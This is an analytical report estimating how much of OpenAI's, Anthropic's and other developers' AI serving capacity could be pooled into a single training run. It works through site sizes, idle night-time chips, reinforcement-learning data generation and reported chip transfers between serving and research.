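Most AI chips are not at the well-known giant sites. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI analysis, Epoch AI's site data covered about 26% of the world's AI capacity at the end of March 2026, or about 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100e. The rest was at sites Epoch AI had not yet studied.

Many of these were small, but not all. Coverage rose from about 15% in late 2025, when the database had 13 sites, to 44% by September 2026, when it had 86. Some of the increase came from new construction, and some from researchers finding large sites that already existed. Because the database adds the biggest sites first, it poorly shows how an individual firm spreads its chips.

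The remaining untracked capacity is probably mostly at sites below 100 megawatts, which Epoch AI says could add up to a significant amount. A 100-megawatt site holds about 69,000 H100e if it uses H100s, or 121,000 if it uses GB200s. Sites of this size are common even in Epoch AI's database, which lists 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. The five most powerful account for 3.9 gigawatts, and the other 91 average about 123 megawatts each, roughly an eighth of New Carlisle.

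OpenAI's four large tracked sites could hold at most 56% of its capacity at the end of 2025, with the rest spread across perhaps dozens of other places.

The table estimates how many serving chips each developer could have had at its largest site, after deducting partner-run capacity. The fourth column assumes the site serves users in the same proportion as the whole fleet, and the last column assumes it serves as many users as it can.

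| Developer | Serving capacity it controls (H100e) | Largest site | Block if all sites have the same mix (H100e) | Largest possible block (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 870,000 | Abilene | 128,000 | 255,000 |
| Google, Gemini only | 790,000 | New Albany | 105,000 | 210,000 |
| Anthropic | 330,000 | New Carlisle | 146,000 | 330,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 300,000 | Temple | 51,000 | 170,000 |
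| SpaceXAI | 140,000 | Colossus 2 | 61,000 | 140,000 |

OpenAI and Google had by far the most serving capacity on paper, but counting only the chips that could have been at one site reduces their totals the most. OpenAI could have had at most 29% of its serving chips at its largest site, and Google at most 27%. All of Anthropic's serving chips could have been at New Carlisle, which has about 700,000 Trainium2 chips.

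Assuming the same mix at every site may overstate OpenAI's largest serving block. Developers have good reason to save their best-connected sites for training, and Epoch AI thinks Fairwater Atlanta probably provides training compute for OpenAI. If Abilene and Atlanta did no serving, the largest serving block was probably at Project Osmium, which had about 150,000 H100e in total, or at an untracked site of perhaps 100,000. Both numbers are close to the 128,000 in the table, so the low estimate does not depend much on which assumption is right.

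A run that takes over the serving chips at its own site is still limited to the size of that site. If half of Abilene served users, stopping that service would let OpenAI train on all 255,000 H100e there instead of half, but the roughly 740,000 H100e serving users at other sites could not help with the coherent part of the run.

A run could span several sites only if the links between them carried its updates quickly enough. Microsoft built the network between its Fairwater sites for such runs, but ordinary serving sites lack such links, and OpenAI's two largest sites at the end of 2025 belonged to different companies, Microsoft and Oracle. These estimates therefore normally limit a run to one site.

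Future sites will raise that limit, though forecasts of their size can change quickly. On October 30, 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100e and speculatively listed Meta as the site's owner and user. Epoch now expects the site to hold about 202,000 B300s and 197,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips. A single run across the whole site would have to handle two generations of chips, as would a run across a pooled fleet.

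### Training work that can run anywhere

Some of the work that goes into a model does not require a coherent run. In reinforcement learning, copies of the model attempt a large number of tasks, such as programming problems, and a program or another model scores each attempt. The training cluster then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. Attempting the tasks is inference, so the copies can work independently, as they do in serving.

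Synthetic data works in a similar way. A finished model writes text, such as worked solutions or rewritten documents, that the developer uses to train another model. The developer can produce this text weeks before the run that uses it, so there is no cycle to keep up with.

The speed of the connection between sites hardly matters for this work, because text is much smaller than the updates that chips exchange in a coherent run. OpenAI's whole serving fleet could write about 2 billion tokens a second in response to short requests, according to Epoch AI's throughput figures, which are probably too high for real fleets. At 4 bytes per token, that is 64 gigabits a second, about a sixth of what the network connection of a single H100 in a training cluster can carry. Sending an updated model back is a larger but less frequent transfer. A 500-gigabyte model like Kimi K2.6 would take 10 seconds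 over one such connection.

Generating answers for reinforcement learning also avoids the chip-type problem, because Hoppers and Blackwells in different places can do it without waiting for each other. Trainiums and TPUs should be able to do the same if the developer's software already runs the model on them, as Anthropic's does. Inference-only chips could also do this work, though they are useless in a coherent run.

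If copies of the model at distant sites take too long to write their answers, the training cluster has to wait or learn from answers that an older version wrote. The developer also has to control the chips, so it can't generate answers on capacity that a cloud partner runs.

The share of a model's training compute that goes to generation is the least certain part of this calculation. Developers rarely disclose how they divide compute between pre-training, generation and the updates in reinforcement learning, and no firm figure exists for the main models of 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, but this does not show how much went to generation, which can take place both in final runs and in other work. The estimate does suggest that much research consists of smaller jobs. Some of these could move to serving sites and free up the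 training cluster, even if the serving chips never worked on the final run.

Without a published share, the best option is to see how the answer changes with it. If the coherent part of the work fills one site, the total capacity that can work on the model is:

total capacity = capacity of the site ÷ (1 − generation's share of the chip time)

The table applies this to Abilene's 255,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

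| Generation's share of chip time | Capacity used at other sites (H100e) | Total working on the model (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28,000 | 283,000 |
| 25% | 85,000 | 340,000 |
| 50% | 255,000 | 510,000 |
| 75% | 765,000 | 1,020,000 |

If generation takes 10% of a run's chip time, the rest of the serving fleet is almost irrelevant, but at 75%, OpenAI could use nearly all of it. A share calculated from a developer's published FLOP might be lower. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip generates tokens, so an hour of generation tends to involve fewer operations than an hour of pre-training on the same chip.

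### OpenAI's fleet, step by step

The table applies every step to OpenAI's serving fleet at the end of 2025. The low case assumes that half of Abilene served users and that generation took 10% of the chip time. The high case assumes that all of Abilene served users and that generation took 50%. Neither generation percentage comes from a published estimate.

| Step | Low (H100e) | High (H100e) | Basis |
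|---|---|---|---|
| Paper figure | 870,000 | 870,000 | OpenAI's disclosed power and reported spending |
| After chip type | 549,000 | 870,000 | chip mix inferred from Nvidia's sales |
| After control | 549,000 | 870,000 | no change, since Microsoft's hosting is already excluded |
| After location | 128,000 | 255,000 | site size estimated, serving share assumed |
| With generation at other sites | 156,000 | 510,000 | share of generation assumed |

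The location step accounts for nearly all of the reduction in how much of the fleet could work on one run. Chip type makes no difference to the final figures, because Abilene contains only Blackwells and the Hoppers elsewhere can generate data. Chip type would matter if OpenAI could link many sites for one run.

In the low case, the serving chips would join about 128,000 H100e of research chips at Abilene, for a total of 283,000 H100e. At 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision, these would supply about 7.6×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, with 4.2×10^26 from the serving chips and 3.4×10^26 from the research chips. Pooling would therefore more than double the size of a run on Abilene's research chips alone. In the high case, the serving chips alone would supply about 1.4×10^27 FLOP, nearly three times the estimate for Grok 4 but well short of the 2.3×10^27 on paper. Both totals are probably too high,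 since they assume the same utilisation for generation as for pre-training.

Errors in the size of the serving fleet matter much less here than they did on paper. Even if the fleet had only 500,000 H100e, the low end of its range, it could supply nearly all of the high figure. The largest uncertainties concern the site:

- If OpenAI could use all 388,000 H100e at Fairwater Atlanta, and all of them served users, the high figure would rise to about 780,000.
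- If Abilene's second building did not start running until January 2026, OpenAI's largest site of its own was Project Osmium, and the high figure would fall to about 300,000.

By November 2026, Abilene had about 1.02 million H100e of Blackwell chips, all for OpenAI. OpenAI's serving fleet may have reached 3.1 million H100e, if the company's total capacity grew fourfold in a year and half of it served users. The same steps then give a low estimate of about 620,000 H100e that could work on one run and a high estimate of 2.04 million, or 20% and 66% of the fleet. Over 90 days, those chips could supply about 1.7×10^27 and 5.5×10^27 FLOP. The usable share hardly changed from the end of 2025 because Abilene grew about as fast as the fleet was assumed to, but the low estimate for late 2026 is larger than the high estimate for the end of 2025.

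## How much serving capacity is idle, and have firms moved it to training?

Probably less than a fifth of a large serving fleet is idle on average, judging by DeepSeek, the Chinese developer with the best public data on this. In early 2025, DeepSeek used its idle serving chips for research and training at night, and Anthropic has reportedly done something similar. OpenAI has said it did the opposite in March 2025, taking chips from research to serve a rush of users.

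How many chips a firm could move depends on what they are doing now:

- Some are idle because most users are asleep. The firm can lend these to training and take them back in the morning.
- Some are in reserve for sudden peaks and breakdowns. They do little most of the time, but the firm may need any of them within seconds.
- The rest are busy answering requests. The firm can free them only by turning users away, giving slower answers or closing a product.

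### How much does the load change over a day?

*A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found daily and weekly cycles in demand throughout a year of production data, even as the number of models in use each day rose from fewer than 100 to more than 400. The size of the daily swing depends on what the operator counts.

*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) describes a platform with more than 10,000 GPUs that runs open models for agents. On weekday nights, requests fell 82.4% from their daytime level, but GPU utilisation fell only 18%, from 74.8% to 61.4%, and power stayed at 80%. Utilisation in this kind of monitoring usually means the share of time a chip is busy, not the share of its peak speed.

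The actual work probably fell by less than the number of requests did, but by more than utilisation did. Requests may have been longer at night than during the day, in which case counting them exaggerates the drop. Utilisation probably understates it, because a chip can look busy while serving far fewer users than it could.

*ROSE* (2026), a paper on using serving chips for reinforcement learning, reports that the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average request rate over 24 hours. A fleet just large enough for that minute would run at about 59% of its capacity on average (1 ÷ 1.7). But in the paper's measurements, the GPUs' processing cores were active only 18.9% of the time and their memory 14.3%. Some waiting is normal when a chip generates answers, but low figures for both cores and memory suggest that much of the capacity was idle.

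Neither paper separates capacity that is idle at night from capacity held in reserve. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) allows a rough split, but its figures come from a simulated fleet. Interactive requests occupy 49% of the chips on average and between 33% and 68% over the day. At the daily peak, 32% of the chips are still free for reserves or less urgent work. The daily cycle leaves another 19% free on average (68% minus 49%).

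Epoch AI says that large AI data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, and attributes the gap to idle time and maintenance. This figure covers sites that train models as well as serve them, so it doesn't measure serving fleets alone. The unused 20% to 40% isn't the share of chips that are idle either, because idle chips still draw some power and busy ones may draw less than their maximum.

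### Why an idle chip isn't always available

At night, the load usually falls a little on every chip, which leaves none of them entirely free. To free whole servers, the operator has to move the remaining users onto fewer copies of the model and shut down the other copies. In the morning, it has to reload the copies it shut down.

Operators also tend to divide their chips between products. According to *ModelLess* (2026), each online service has enough GPUs for its own peak demand, and batch jobs, which don't need a quick answer, run on separate capacity. So a GPU that one service isn't using can't take a waiting batch job.

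Services reach peak demand at different times, so sharing chips between them would reduce the number held in reserve. *C2CServe* (2026) examined three weeks of data on 89 models at Alibaba, a Chinese cloud company, and found that one model's peak often fell in another's quiet period, which made total demand smoother than demand for any single model. But switching a chip between models takes time, because the system must first load the new model's parameters and prepare the chip.

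That delay matters because users expect answers to start quickly. *ModelLess* includes a service target of a typical wait under 2 seconds for the first token, with the service available 99.5% of the time. Batch customers accept waits of minutes or hours, so an operator can run their work on its reserve chips and interrupt it when requests surge. A coherent training run is a poor use for those chips because it stops if it loses any of them.

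Some operators need less spare capacity because they limit what they promise. When load approaches capacity, Alibaba's serving platform commonly sends requests to a less busy cluster, or rejects them if they aren't critical, according to *Simple is Better* (2026).

The reserve is better suited to generating answers for reinforcement learning. *ROSE* proposes keeping two models in each GPU's memory, one to answer users and one to attempt training tasks, and shifting the GPU's computing power between them. In the paper's tests, two simpler methods missed the targets for users' waiting time and slowed the training work. One switched whole GPUs between the jobs, and the other ran both jobs side by side without coordination.

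Lending serving chips to training was proposed before ChatGPT. *Aryl* (2022) described an operator whose serving load peaked for about four hours at night and was lowest before dawn, while training jobs waited in long queues. It proposed running some of those jobs on the idle serving machines. The operator trained on Nvidia's V100 GPUs and served on the less powerful T4, and at most 21% of its training jobs could run on any GPU type. This hardware difference is a smaller obstacle now that developers train and serve on many of the same chips.

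### DeepSeek's serving fleet at night

In early 2025, DeepSeek published statistics for one day of its online service, from noon on February 27 to noon on February 28, Beijing time. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, in servers (nodes) of eight GPUs. It used 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average. When load fell at night, DeepSeek moved some nodes from serving to research and training.

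DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), and reported that the final run took about 2.79 million GPU-hours. The idle capacity compares with that run as follows:

- At the peak, 278 × 8 = 2,224 GPUs were serving, 1.09 times as many as in V3's training cluster.
- The average was 1,814 GPUs, so 410 were free of serving work on average, or 18% of the peak fleet.
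- Over 24 hours, those 410 GPUs provide about 9,800 GPU-hours.
- At that rate, the idle time alone would supply V3's 2.79 million GPU-hours in about 283 days.
- The whole peak fleet, working day and night, would supply them in about 52 days.

The idle chips would therefore take more than five times as long as the whole fleet to do the same work. The number available would also vary through the day. If all the spare capacity came in eight hours of the night, DeepSeek could use about 1,230 GPUs during those hours, more than half of its peak fleet, and none by day. A training job can run on this schedule if it saves its progress each morning and restarts each night. Restarts should waste little time, since even 10 minutes, Meta's upper figure for a 100,000-GPU job, is about 2% of an eight-hour night.

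DeepSeek's figures are unusually good evidence because they count the chips assigned to serving. Those chips could clearly do both jobs, since DeepSeek used the same type of GPU and the same number formats for serving and training. But the figures describe a single day at a company with a few thousand serving GPUs, and DeepSeek didn't say which research or training jobs ran on the released nodes. The 2.79 million GPU-hours also exclude experiments before the final run.

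### How much could idle chips add to an OpenAI run?

OpenAI has not published its daily load, so any estimate has to use the load pattern of another fleet. The table applies three such patterns to OpenAI's serving fleet of about 870,000 H100e at the end of 2025, assuming the fleet was just large enough for its daily peak.

| Pattern | Average load as a share of the peak | Idle H100e at OpenAI, on average |
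|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's nodes | 82% | 160,000 |
| *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (simulated) | 72% | 240,000 |
| *ROSE*'s request rates | 59% | 360,000 |

The DeepSeek figure deserves the most weight, since the others rest on a simulation and on request counts. Even 160,000 may be too high, because demand varies less over the day for a company with users in many time zones, and OpenAI may already fill quiet hours with batch jobs or research. But the table leaves out any reserve capacity above the daily peak, which could be large.

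Most of these idle chips would be at the wrong sites for a coherent run. If half of Abilene served users and its serving load followed DeepSeek's pattern, about 23,500 H100e there would be idle on average. Together with the research half, that makes 151,000 H100e for the coherent part of a run. Idle chips at other sites, about 137,000 H100e, could generate training data. How many of them the run could use depends on how much generation it needs:

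- If generation takes 10% of the chip time, the run needs about 17,000 H100e at other sites. Idle chips would then contribute about 40,000 in total.
- If generation takes 50%, the run could use all 137,000, and the total contribution would be 160,000.

OpenAI could therefore have used 5% to 18% of its serving fleet on one model without turning any users away. At 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision, these chips would supply 1.1×10^26 to 4.3×10^26 FLOP over 90 days. Abilene's research chips alone would supply about 3.4×10^26, so adding the idle serving chips would have increased the run's compute by between a third and about 125%. The upper end also requires the developer to store data that idle chips generate at night and use it by day, which suits synthetic data better than the repeated cycles of reinforcement learning.

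On average, the remaining 710,000 or so H100e were serving users. Using them for training would have degraded or cut off service for some of those users.

### Chips that firms have moved

Anthropic reportedly moves chips between serving and training every day. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) described this practice at Project Rainier, Amazon's group of Trainium2 data centers in Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. Most of the chips ran inference. In the evening, Anthropic used some of them for training runs, which it paused during the day when customers needed more capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), citing one unnamed source, also reported that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

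Neither report gives the number of chips involved, but the practice is the same as DeepSeek's, on a fleet hundreds of times larger. It also suggests that many of the chips at New Carlisle, the Indiana site, were already serving users. If so, pooling would have added less to a training run there.

The clearest account of a transfer from research to serving comes from OpenAI. In March 2025, it released an image generator that set off a craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that a shortage of GPUs had forced the company to borrow computing capacity from research and slow down some features, as reported in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect "forced OpenAI to do a lot of unnatural things"*.

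Greg Brockman confirmed the transfer in a video that December, according to The Star's *Sam Altman’s cringe AI thirst trap says a lot about the future* (2025). He said OpenAI had decided to "take a bunch of compute from research and move it to our deployment", which he called "sacrificing the future for the present". Neither man said how many chips OpenAI moved or for how long.

Moving capacity from training to serving is technically easier than the reverse, because serving doesn't need all the chips in one place. The transfer therefore shows that a developer can reassign capacity quickly, but not that a scattered serving fleet could train a model.

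OpenAI also freed serving chips by closing its video generator, Sora. A notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) says Sora has been unavailable since April 26, 2026. Accounts of where the capacity went differ slightly. Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI wanted the computing power for its coding and enterprise products. City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens* says OpenAI was focusing on research and robotics, though it also mentions limited computing capacity.

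The first account is more specific about the chips, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the Journal that focusing its compute would help it serve "enterprises and developers", so most of the capacity probably went from one group of users to another. By October 2026, OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

Training pauses in the summer of 2026 could have freed chips for serving. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns. Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer. Neither company appears to have said how it used the affected chips, which could have served customers, run other experiments or stayed idle. Finding out would require weekly figures on serving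 capacity, which neither company publishes.

### Anthropic's compute: shared and scarce

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's S-1 describes the company's compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". This fits the reports of night-time training and means that Anthropic does not keep a fixed serving fleet. The company can change the number of chips that serve users from hour to hour, within the limits of chip type and location.

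Anthropic's behaviour supports the filing's claim that demand has consistently exceeded available compute. Besides capping usage at peak hours, it limited free use and raised some prices because it lacked computing power, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. It has also become willing to use data centers as small as 50 megawatts, after first looking for much larger ones. The claim could still be self-serving, since a company about to sell shares has a reason to advertise strong demand, but Anthropic can also face lawsuits over false statements in an S-1.

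Anthropic also has a strong reason to leave few chips idle. Its contracts with Google and Amazon set minimum payments that it owes whether or not it uses the capacity, so leaving a chip idle saves almost nothing. When customer demand falls at night, Anthropic can train models or run experiments on the chips at little extra cost. Some of the serving fleet's apparent idle time is therefore probably already used for research, and counting it as spare capacity for a pooled training run would count it twice.

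During the day, customers wait for chips that Anthropic has assigned to research, which receives most of its compute. Anthropic could probably enlarge a training run more cheaply by postponing some of that research than by taking chips from customers, which would reduce its revenue. In the first half of 2026, it earned more than $5 of revenue for every dollar of serving compute ($16.3 billion of revenue on at most $3.0 billion of compute).
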